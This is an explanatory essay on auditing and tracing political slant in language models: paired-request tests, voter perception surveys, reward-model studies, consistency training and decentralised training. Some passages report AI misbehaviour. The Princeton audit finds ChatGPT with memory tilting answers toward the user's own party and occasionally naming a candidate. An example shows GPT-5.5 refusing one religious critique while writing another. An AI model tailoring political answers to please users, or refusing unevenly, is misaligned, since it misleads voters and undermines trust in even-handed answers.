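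Comparing a model's responses to paired requests from opposing political sides works only if the two requests are equally reasonable. If one request relies on a false claim, an accurate model will look biased. A model can also score perfectly by refusing both requests or doing both badly, so the auditor has to measure refusals and quality as well.

Anthropic published a test of this kind in late 2025. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* reports scores of 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. On a separate measure, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Claude models refused 3–5% of requests and Llama 4 refused 9%.

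OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from about the same time, varied how politically charged the questions were. It looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without good reason. It reported almost no bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. A critique carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, objects to counting unequal coverage as a fault, because some views, such as flat-earth theory, don't need equal coverage.

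OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses concern recipes, code and homework. If one response in 500 were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 5% of the political responses. The figure would be much more useful as a share of political conversations.

### When developers grade themselves

Both companies chose the questions, defined bias and used their own models as judges, and both have a commercial interest in a good result. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues in *AI's Political Architecture* (Free Systems) that a model may fail to detect a slant it shares, and that the public won't trust a company's grade for its own product anyway. Hall discloses paid advisory work for Meta and a16z crypto on unrelated matters.

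An AI judge's mistakes don't necessarily favour its maker. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), models classifying news articles often labelled neutral ones as left-leaning, an error that would exaggerate a left-wing slant. They recognised 19.2% of far-left material but only 2.0% of far-right material.

Anthropic released its questions and grading prompts, which is the best answer to the conflict of interest because critics can rerun the test with a different judge. The company has kept publishing such results, including in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, and told the Post that it tests for bias before every launch. In October 2026 OpenAI still promised on its election page to monitor its models for bias, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), but this promise alone gives outsiders nothing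 to check.

### Asking Democrats and Republicans

The public can judge a model's slant if neither the developer nor the model should. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed the answers side by side to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of their slant. Respondents, even many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

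Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's. Respondents' average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. xAI ranked second for perceived left-wing slant, and its Grok model ranked first in a later run in late summer 2025.

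The researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance. Respondents found the new answers less slanted and better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) adds that perceived slant fell most among Republicans. A developer can therefore reduce perceived slant considerably without retraining.

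These ratings measure what users notice, which matters for trust, but not whether an answer is true. Hall concedes that an accurate answer may strike people as biased, and the researchers deliberately chose topics that depend more on values than on facts. The neutral answers contained more words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex". A developer who trained on such ratings might get a model that adds these words to an argument that still favours one side, much as earlier models learned to add jargon. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every update.

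The public's ranking differs sharply from the Post's. DeepSeek's models seemed neutral to Americans in 2025, yet DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time in the Post's test. Grok ranked furthest left with the public but gave the most right-leaning answers in the Post's test. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right and Gemini's the left, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). The companies had released new models between the two rankings, so differences in method can't explain the whole gap. A claim that a company's chatbot leans left or right means little unless the model version, the questions and the judge are given.

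### Testing people's own accounts

Most audits send questions through an API, a connection for software that bypasses the consumer product. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that when a study of election answers criticised Claude, Anthropic objected that some of its safeguards may not have been active in the API. The researchers replied that they had compared the API with the website and found similar results. A plain API test also can't show how a chatbot adapts to someone it has talked to for months. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* argued early on that bias depends on how people use a chatbot as well as on the model.

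Just before the midterm elections of November 2026, researchers at Princeton tested whether ChatGPT's memory of past conversations changed the political slant of its answers. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent each question four times through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being told which had used memory.

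CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents preliminary results on how ChatGPT's memory setting affects its answers. Because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same, the researchers subtracted the usual difference between two answers with the same setting from the difference between answers with different settings. This left a memory effect of 0.12 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. They were at least a point closer to that party in 19% of cases and at least a point further away in 14%.

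The average change was small, but some answers changed a lot. The first version of the Algorithms+Elections Project's report (2026) describes a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer scored 0 without memory, but with memory it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made such a recommendation. More often, the answers differed in what they emphasised.

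An ordinary audit would miss this, since the average for all users doesn't change if the answers Democrats get move left and the answers Republicans get move right by the same amount. The Princeton design may understate the effect, because ChatGPT can sometimes see a user's name and rough location even with memory off. But people willing to install a research extension may not be typical users, and the shift wasn't statistically clear for Republicans alone.

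The team repeated the audit a week after the election with 167 users. The shift towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations, which could more easily be chance (p = 0.07). When users now asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026). Most of these answers favoured Democrats, and half came with memory off. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the campaign or the past tense caused the change. Either way, a test from late October would have been a poor guide to how ChatGPT answered in mid-November.

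### Other countries and other scales

An American left–right scale can't capture every slant. A study in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* compared 19 models from the United States, China, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures born after 1850, in the six official languages of the United Nations, and then to rate how positive its description was on a five-point scale. Flash.gr's *Το ChatGPT και τα άλλα chatbots δεν είναι αμερόληπτα*, a Greek news report, says Western models were more positive about people associated with human rights and inclusion, and Chinese models about those associated with state stability and economic control. Models from the same country also differed. Grok was closer to conservative nationalism and Gemini to progressive and environmental values.

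Asking a model to describe people avoids forcing it to give an opinion, and including many people limits the influence of a few famous names on the result. The method's weakness is that each model graded its own descriptions. A model that classifies praise of a party leader as factual will rate its description as neutral. A single outside judge would have made the models easier to compare, but would have added its own national outlook.

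Alali and colleagues found a similar national pattern by asking models directly. DeepSeek supported the Chinese government's position on all five questions about China, while most other models opposed it on most of those questions. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the researchers asked in. An English-only audit would therefore miss the answers that Turkish and Greek users get about the Aegean islands.

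A left–right scale can also hide favouritism towards one party over others on the same side. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented profiles of Japanese voters. For left-leaning voters, all five converged on the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held the same positions on the relevant issues.

### Four meanings of neutral

An auditor must decide what counts as neutral before measuring a model's slant. Suppose a user asks whether broad tariffs are good for the American economy, and a model replies that they mostly aren't, because economists generally find that tariffs raise prices, although they protect some jobs. Whether this answer is neutral depends on the standard the auditor uses.

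| Standard | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|
| Midpoint between the parties | Leans Democratic in 2026, because Republican leaders defend tariffs |
| Public opinion | Depends on what a current poll shows |
| Expert consensus | Neutral, and an evenly balanced answer would favour tariffs |
| Equal treatment | Undecided until the model answers a comparable question about a left-wing policy |

The midpoint between the parties is easy to explain, but it moves whenever a party changes its position. As the LessWrong essay points out, most Republicans cited the evidence against tariffs before Trump. A reply citing that evidence would have been close to the midpoint then, so a model can acquire a slant by this measure even if its answers stay the same.

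Using public opinion as the benchmark gives more weight to voters than to party leaders. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* (2023) describes a tool that Stanford researchers built to compare models with public opinion. But the auditor still has to choose between matching the majority and giving each view space in proportion to its support. Most Americans favour the death penalty, so an answer that gives both sides equal space is to the left of the public, even though the Post would have coded it as balanced. The auditor also has to choose which country's public to use.

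Expert consensus settles only the factual part of the question, as with the minimum wage. A model that gave an unqualified recommendation based on the economists' findings on prices would go beyond those findings.

Testing whether a model treats both sides equally avoids having to define a political centre. For example, many economists are sceptical of both tariffs and rent control, and rent control is more popular on the left. If the model states the economists' doubts about tariffs plainly but heavily qualifies their doubts about rent control, it favours the left, even if each answer seems reasonable alone. Equal treatment is probably the fairest standard for a model that serves both sides, but it depends on finding policies for which the evidence is equally strong, and partisans will dispute which policies are comparable.

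American policy doesn't settle the choice. The truth-seeking principle in the federal purchasing order supports the reply about tariffs, but an official could object to that reply if they took the order's neutrality principle to mean the midpoint between the parties. The FTC's proposal seems to favour the economists.

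## Finding where a political slant came from

Testing a finished model can show that it has a political slant, but not what caused it. A developer that replaces its raters will waste money if the slant came from the pretraining text, and a regulator that wants to prove deliberate steering has to rule out accidental causes. A slant has at least six possible causes, and several may affect the same model.

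### Six explanations and what each predicts

| Possible cause | How it would work | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The documents contain more text, or better text, from one side | The base model, meaning the model as pretraining leaves it, already leans that way |
| Raters' politics | Raters honestly prefer answers they agree with | The slant changes when people with other politics judge the same answers |
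| Rating instructions | Raters apply a rule that favours one side | The slant changes when the same raters get different instructions |
| Harmlessness and fairness | Training against insults and discrimination carries over to policy | The slant is largest on topics such as race, religion and gender |
| Factual accuracy | True statements support one side more often | The slant appears after training on facts alone, mainly on topics such as climate change |
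| Other models' outputs | The developer trains on answers or ratings from a slanted model | The slant changes when the developer uses a different model |

Researchers often infer the cause of a political slant from patterns in finished models' answers, but most of these patterns fit several explanations. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) found that all the models it tested scored as left-libertarian on a political questionnaire, and suggested that this was because they had learned from similar text. But their developers may also have hired raters through the same vendors, pursued similar aims or trained on the same model's outputs.

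*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found the strongest libertarian-left lean in English, while Turkish, Slovenian and Romanian prompts produced more centrist or right-leaning answers, depending on the model. Differences in pretraining text could explain this. Feedback training could also explain it, if developers collect most of their comparisons in English and that training has less effect in other languages.

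The link between model size and political slant is just as ambiguous. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German quiz that matches voters with parties, and found that larger models leaned more towards left-wing parties. This could be because larger models absorb more of the political opinion in their training text, or because they know more facts. To separate these explanations, researchers have to isolate a stage of training.

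### Before and after feedback training

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared base models with models that OpenAI and AI21 Labs had trained on human feedback. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer option in 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. They then scored how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 groups of people, with 1 for a perfect match.

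| Model | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ada, base | 0.810 | 0.798 | −0.012 |
| text-ada-001, after feedback | 0.707 | 0.696 | −0.011 |
| OpenAI's davinci, base | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 |
| text-davinci-003, after feedback | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 |
| AI21's j1-grande, base | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta, after feedback | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 |

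Text-davinci-003 matched liberals clearly better than conservatives, but it matched both groups less well than davinci did. It usually put more than 99% of the probability on one option, while real groups are divided. If liberals split 70 to 30 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always answers yes scores 0.7 for similarity, and one that answers at random scores 0.8. The newer model had moved towards the most common liberal answer and away from the range of liberal opinion. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which fits how a low β amplifies majorities.

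Feedback training did not shift every model to the left. The small text-ada-001 stayed slightly closer to conservatives, and Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's trained model as similar to the base models, though it moved a little towards liberals. The companies had not fully described their models, so each base model and its trained version may differ in more than feedback training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a larger comparison by Potter and colleagues, in which 18 models favoured Biden over Trump, more strongly after post-training. Text-davinci-003 shifted in the same direction.

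OpenAI's trained models best matched the views of people who were liberal, well educated, well paid and not religious. InstructGPT's raters were mostly young and had degrees, and almost none were over 65, so they are an obvious possible source of the slant. But Santurkar and colleagues point out that OpenAI has not disclosed the data or the raters behind its commercial models. People at OpenAI with similar views may also have written the raters' instructions, which would produce the same match.

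Feedback training can also make a model more balanced. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to two versions of Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B, one from before post-training and one from after. The base model often completed them in a partisan voice, but not always from the same side. It called abortion access a right and "Medicare for All" a disaster. The trained version set out arguments on both sides or gave a neutral description.

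Tam also used a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, which had learned to tell Republican from Democratic members of Congress by their tweets. Its scores on the 84 sentences spanned 1.75 in the base model and 0.40 in the trained one. Yet the probe could still tell the parties' tweets apart in the trained model, and in earlier research, pushing that model's activity in the partisan direction had made it write partisan text. Tam concludes that training disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its answers without removing it, and worries that a long conversation with an obvious partisan could reconnect the two.

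That worry is plausible, given the small shifts in the Princeton audit when ChatGPT remembered its users, but Tam didn't test it. The probe had learned only from the trained version, so its scores for the base model may not measure partisanship. Even for the trained version, the average score leaned Republican although the answers were balanced. This seems to be partly because the model's formal, numbered lists resembled a format that Republicans used more often in the tweets. An auditor who relied on the probe alone would have reported a right-wing slant that readers could not see.

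Tam suggests that forced choices explain much of the left-wing slant in earlier studies. Differences in training may matter too. Meta used DPO without reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1 and may have rewarded balance more than OpenAI did in 2022.

### Political scores from reward models

Researchers can test the effect of preference data more directly by scoring political statements with a reward model. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements for *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in length and style. Three public reward models, trained on standard preference datasets, all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Some of the slant can therefore be present before reinforcement learning starts.

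Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found something that seems to conflict with this. Elle had seven public reward models score the answer options to Pew questions, then converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a group of survey respondents. The models best matched Americans from the South with less formal education, and they matched people at either ideological extreme poorly. If preference data simply passed on the views of educated, liberal raters, the models should have matched educated liberals best.

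One reward model, UltraRM, appears in both studies, and the two results can both be true. A reward model that scores the liberal option 0.2 higher than the conservative one would count as 55% liberal by Elle's method, so it would resemble a divided group more than a group of committed liberals. But the liberal option still scores higher, and strong optimisation could make it the trained model's usual answer. To predict how a trained model will behave, it is more useful to know which side scores higher than which group the scores resemble. Elle's result is still a good reason not to guess the raters' politics from the demographic group a reward model matches most closely.

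### Training on facts alone

Fulay and colleagues also tested whether accuracy alone could produce a slant. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, without any human preference data. They used four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt models into false answers
- FEVER, which contains claims based on Wikipedia
- SciQ, which contains science questions
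- 4,000 very simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini

Only about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets concerned politics, and the researchers removed this material before training. They built the reward models on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models, ranging from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size, the reward models still scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap usually grew with size. Because the training method was the same for every size, this is better evidence that size matters than comparisons between different companies' models.

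Each figure below is the sum of a regression's overall effect and its effect for that topic. A minus sign means left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order within each column can be compared.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Infrastructure | −1.08 | −0.04 |
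| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Training on facts clearly changed how the models scored political statements, but the pattern doesn't follow the scientific evidence. If the models leaned left because the left is more often right about the facts, they should have leaned furthest on climate change. They leaned more than three times as far left on labour unions as on climate change, and nearly twice as far on LGBTQ+ rights, where much of the dispute is about values. On the death penalty they favoured the right.

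Wording may be part of the cause. A simple model that used only sequences of up to three words showed a similar slant when trained on the machine-written facts, but not on the other three datasets. The base models may also have learned to associate the sober style of reference works with left-leaning positions. GPT-3.5 could also have contributed by stating the left's case more accurately than the right's, in which case a model trained on facts would be correct to prefer it. Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. A useful control would be a reward model trained on something neither factual nor political, such as correct grammar, because accuracy would not be the explanation if that model also leaned left.

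### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so pretraining can influence the scores before any rater does. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every entry in the model's vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

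These ten models had different training data, so the researchers ran a controlled test. They trained one reward model from Llama and one from Gemma on the same 77,000 comparisons, with the same settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first third of training, but it never closed. With a second dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap. When they added models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, 100,000 comparisons were not enough.

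The reward models started from models that Meta and Google had already post-trained. But Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the versions that had only been pretrained, so pretraining is the most likely source.

A base model can therefore affect the result twice, through the starting probabilities and through the reward. If the starting model gives an answer 60% of the time and the reward model has inherited a bonus of 0.1 for it, training with β at 0.1 raises the answer's share to 80%, even if the raters are neutral.

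The study measured broad values rather than party politics, and its results on moral vocabulary don't fit a left–right scale. Psychologists often associate care and fairness with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity with conservatives. Llama-based reward models gave higher scores to words about fairness and authority, while Gemma-based ones gave higher scores to words about care, loyalty and sanctity. The experiment shows that training on identical comparisons can produce reward models with different values, but it doesn't show that pretraining is the main cause of a left-wing slant.

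### Does harmlessness lead to the left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the slant follows from the aims of training. Developers want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. A harmless model avoids hate speech and exclusion, aims that Hagendorff considers closest to progressive morality. An honest model follows the scientific evidence, so it contradicts denial of climate change or the benefits of vaccines, which is more common on the far right. He concludes that harmless and honest models "must necessarily exhibit left-wing political bias", and that researchers who call this a defect are arguing against the aims of training.

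Hagendorff's argument is weakest where it moves from harmlessness to left-wing views. People on both sides of many political disputes want to prevent harm but disagree about who is being harmed. Opponents of abortion count harm to the foetus, and supporters of tougher policing point to the victims of crime. An instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle such disputes until someone decides which harms count. Hagendorff himself acknowledges that a "right-wing alignment" might emphasise community, authority and sacredness, and says that developers haven't considered these values. If so, the slant comes from the values developers chose to put in their instructions, and they could have chosen others.

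He could reply that nearly every developer in a liberal democracy will make similar choices, because customers and the law punish discrimination. This would explain why so many models lean the same way, but it doesn't fit the results by topic very well. Concern about discrimination should matter most for LGBTQ+ rights and immigration, but the reward models that Fulay and colleagues took from other developers leaned further left on infrastructure than on either, though the margins of error are wide.

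Hagendorff's point about honesty is stronger, although an accurate answer about vaccines isn't slanted if judged against expert consensus. He cites Fulay and colleagues as evidence that truthfulness moves models to the left because of scientific consensus, but consensus can't easily explain why models also lean left on labour unions.

He also argues that genuine neutrality would mean moral relativism or indifference to harm. A developer can, however, ask for neutrality on disputed values but not on clear facts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Tam's results show that ordinary post-training can balance answers about disputed values, at least in one small model.

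### Tracing a slant stage by stage

A developer with access to every stage could settle much of this by experiment. It would first need a few thousand pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, of similar length and quality. Partisans should write their own side's statements, so that the result doesn't depend on how one model portrays the two positions. The pairs should cover disputes about facts, disputes about values, and topics with and without a link to discrimination.

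The developer then tests the same pairs of statements at each stage of training. It compares the probabilities the base model gives the two statements after several neutral openings, and repeats this once the model has learned to imitate raters' written answers, since those answers may have a slant of their own. It then compares the scores the reward model gives the two statements. Finally, it compares the finished model's probabilities and has people from both parties judge the model's open-ended answers.

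The formula for the ideal trained model connects these measurements:

log of final odds = log of starting odds + reward gap/β

For example, a base model might favour neither side, then give the left-leaning answer 55% of the time after imitation training, which adds 0.2 to the log odds. If the reward model scores that answer 0.1 higher and β is 0.1, reinforcement learning should add another 1.0 and raise the share to 77%. If the finished model gives the answer 90% of the time, a further 1.0 is unexplained, and the developer should look for another reward signal or a slanted system prompt. A share below 77% would be less surprising, because real training stops short of the theoretical optimum.

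This tells the developer which stage added the slant, but not whether a gap in the reward model came from the raters, their instructions or the base model. To separate the raters from the instructions, the developer can have two teams judge the same answers under two sets of instructions. The results might look like this, with each figure giving the share of comparisons that the left-leaning answer wins:

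| Raters | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 55% | 52% |
| Politically balanced team | 53.5% | 50.5% |

Here the instructions account for 3 percentage points and the choice of team for 1.5. If the original instructions were vague and raters fell back on their own views, changing the team would have a larger effect in the first column than in the second.

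For an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two cells, the developer needs about 4,300 comparisons in each, or around 17,000 in total. At three minutes per comparison and $15 an hour, the wages come to about $13,000, far less than the smaller vendor contracts that Lambert describes. The developer would need more comparisons to measure the effect of the team, which is smaller. The work should also be spread over many raters, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other.

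Next, the developer trains a reward model on each set of labels and scores the paired statements again. Repeating this with a second base model, as Christian and colleagues did, shows how much of the gap comes from the base model. Leaving out all comparisons about race, religion and gender would test the harmlessness explanation. Replacing machine-written answers or ratings with those of a different model would test whether the slant was copied from the model that produced them. Each version also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because a difference between single runs may be due to chance.

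None of the studies in this section swapped the raters or the instructions, and outsiders can't do so for a company's existing data. For open models such as Llama, they can compare the published versions. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they don't have the base model, the reward model, the comparisons, the full instructions or a description of the raters. They can measure the slant in the answers, but they can't establish how much the raters, the instructions and pretraining each contributed to it. Without a leak like the one from xAI, they also can't establish whether anyone intended it.

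### Reducing a slant without knowing its cause

Developers can reduce a slant without finding its source. The easiest method is to instruct the model to be neutral, which made answers seem less slanted to the Americans whom Westwood and colleagues surveyed. But when Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public prompt for even-handedness, the framing became more even and the answers became less helpful by about the same amount. Prompts don't work well on reward models. When Elle told them to answer as members of a particular group, their scores hardly moved closer to that group's opinions.

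Retraining can have a much larger effect. Phan and colleagues cite work by David Rozado in which modest fine-tuning moved models to arbitrary positions on the political spectrum. Their own method, consistency training, rewards a model for treating the two sides alike. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 gave a long, harsh critique of Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam, offering a more qualified critique instead.

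The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on about 1,000 prompts. On half of the prompts, they rewarded the model for giving direct and substantial help with political requests. For the other half, another model had written a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and a judge gave the highest scores to answers whose framing fell midway between the two. The researchers multiplied this score by a separate helpfulness score, so the model could not earn a high reward by refusing or hedging.

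| Model | Even framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

Phan and colleagues call the last column "Helpfulness Consistency", but it is an average over all answers. A model that helped one side fully and the other side half as much would score 75%, the same as a model that helped both sides moderately well. A score of 95.1% still limits any double standard, since the two sides can differ by at most about 10 points. The ranking favors the trained model, because the researchers used the same list of manipulation techniques to train it and to test framing. Its result on Anthropic's paired requests is more convincing, because it had not trained on them. Its score there rose from 82%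 to 98%, while GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%.

The method depends on the two answers that define the midpoint. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and also judged the training answers. If its left-leaning answer were mild and its right-leaning answer extreme, the midpoint would lean right, and the trained model would learn to treat that slant as balance. The researchers checked the quality of these answers but have not tested versions written by people. Their topics are American or Western, and they tested single replies rather than long conversations.

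Consistency training could achieve so much with 1,000 prompts because it rewards balance directly. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 comparisons to reduce an inherited difference, but those comparisons were not chosen to change the values that the researchers measured. A late correction can also succeed when the slant arose earlier. The original cause may remain in the base model or the preference data, so the developer has to repeat the paired tests whenever it trains the model again.

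## Spreading the computation across many owners

Outsiders can't inspect most of what shaped a leading company's model, and some developers want to take training out of such companies' hands by spreading the computation over machines that belong to many people. They claim that this prevents any single company's politics or profits from determining what the model says. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* makes this case for Bittensor, a network that pays people in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, for work on AI. According to the filing, models from a handful of corporations inherit "their values, biases, and interests", and Bittensor is an alternative to them as Bitcoin is to government money.

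The argument assumes that whoever owns the machines decides what the model learns. This is true only if the owners also choose the training text and rewards, because the machines only do arithmetic on those inputs.

### How strangers' computers train one model

In a data centre, many machines work on different examples and combine their proposed changes to the model after every step. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years to train this way over a typical upload connection.

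The main remedy is to exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, each participant trains a copy of the model alone for many steps and then sends only the total change. The network averages everyone's changes, updates the model and starts another round. In the original DiLoCo experiments, participants could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But the loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI estimates that a network of 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a data centre to get the same result.

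Participants also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each participant divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Participants added most of what they had left out to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

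A network that lets strangers join also has to check that they have done the work. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after one participant's change. It compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Participants who copy someone else's work tend to improve the model's predictions more on other text than on their own, and they get a negative score. Gauntlet also rescales the changes so that nobody can dominate the average by sending a very large one.

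These checks leave participants very little influence over the model's content. Their work counts only if it helps the model predict the text the organisers chose. A participant who thinks the text is politically slanted can't correct the slant by contributing differently, and can only leave.

### The runs so far

Volunteers have trained small models together for years. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a community that used consumer hardware to finish a training run in 22 days, when a standard eight-GPU server would have taken over three months. Prime Intellect, an American company, then used up to 112 GPUs in 14 groups to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Nous Research's Psyche network trained a 40-billion-parameter model, Consilience, on 1.2 trillion tokens. Both projects admitted only approved participants. Lidin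 and colleagues tested Consilience's first version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and it scored 24.2%, no better than guessing.

Anyone could join the training run for Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on Bittensor. At least 70 participants took part, with an average of 16.9 contributing to each round, and they trained the model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this is good evidence that the method works, but not that the model could compete with the best in 2026.

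Joining was also expensive. Each participant needed eight GPUs, according to Lidin and colleagues. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost at about $50 an hour for all eight, or $36,000 for a 30-day month, but Cruz writes for Macrocosmos, which builds a rival system on Bittensor.

Splitting the model into consecutive groups of layers lets people join with a single GPU, because no machine has to hold the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, July 2026) describes how the company Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B this way. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, helped to train the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. For the same computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a data centre would have. But Pluralis controlled who could join, and only its own machines averaged the contributions. Avraham and colleagues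 acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized".

Macrocosmos's Orion-100B run was larger but much shorter. The company used 48 GPUs in five American data centres and stopped after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run tested the system but didn't produce a useful model. Macrocosmos plans to admit outside participants later. When it tried this in June 2025, overload and attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

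Developers continue to announce new runs. At a Bittensor conference in September 2026, a team called Chutes reported an 8-billion-parameter run that cost $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026). The release gives no test results for the model.

### How far behind they are

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised models had used about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models overall. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent rate of about fivefold a year for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

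Epoch AI considers much larger training runs technically feasible on networks of machines with many owners, but it doesn't expect these networks to gather enough machines this decade. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, could at its peak have trained a model of GPT-4's generation in 100 days. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin could train a leading model, but nobody has built one for AI.

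The 2026 runs don't seem to have kept up with the trend of 20-fold growth a year, which would require a run of roughly 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026. The usual rough estimate of a run's computation is six operations per parameter per token. This gives 4.8 × 10²³ operations for Covenant-72B, about 2.6 × 10²² for Pluralis-8B and 7 × 10²⁰ for Orion-100B. The Covenant-72B figure is still within the range that Epoch AI reported for earlier runs.

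Prime Intellect, one of the field's pioneers, has also moved closer to ordinary practice. It trained its larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised setting. In July 2026 it raised $130 million from investors including Nvidia, Intel and Dell, and it reports over $100 million in annualised revenue, according to SVDaily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). Like other AI companies, it now has investors and customers to satisfy.

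### Who chose the data and the reward

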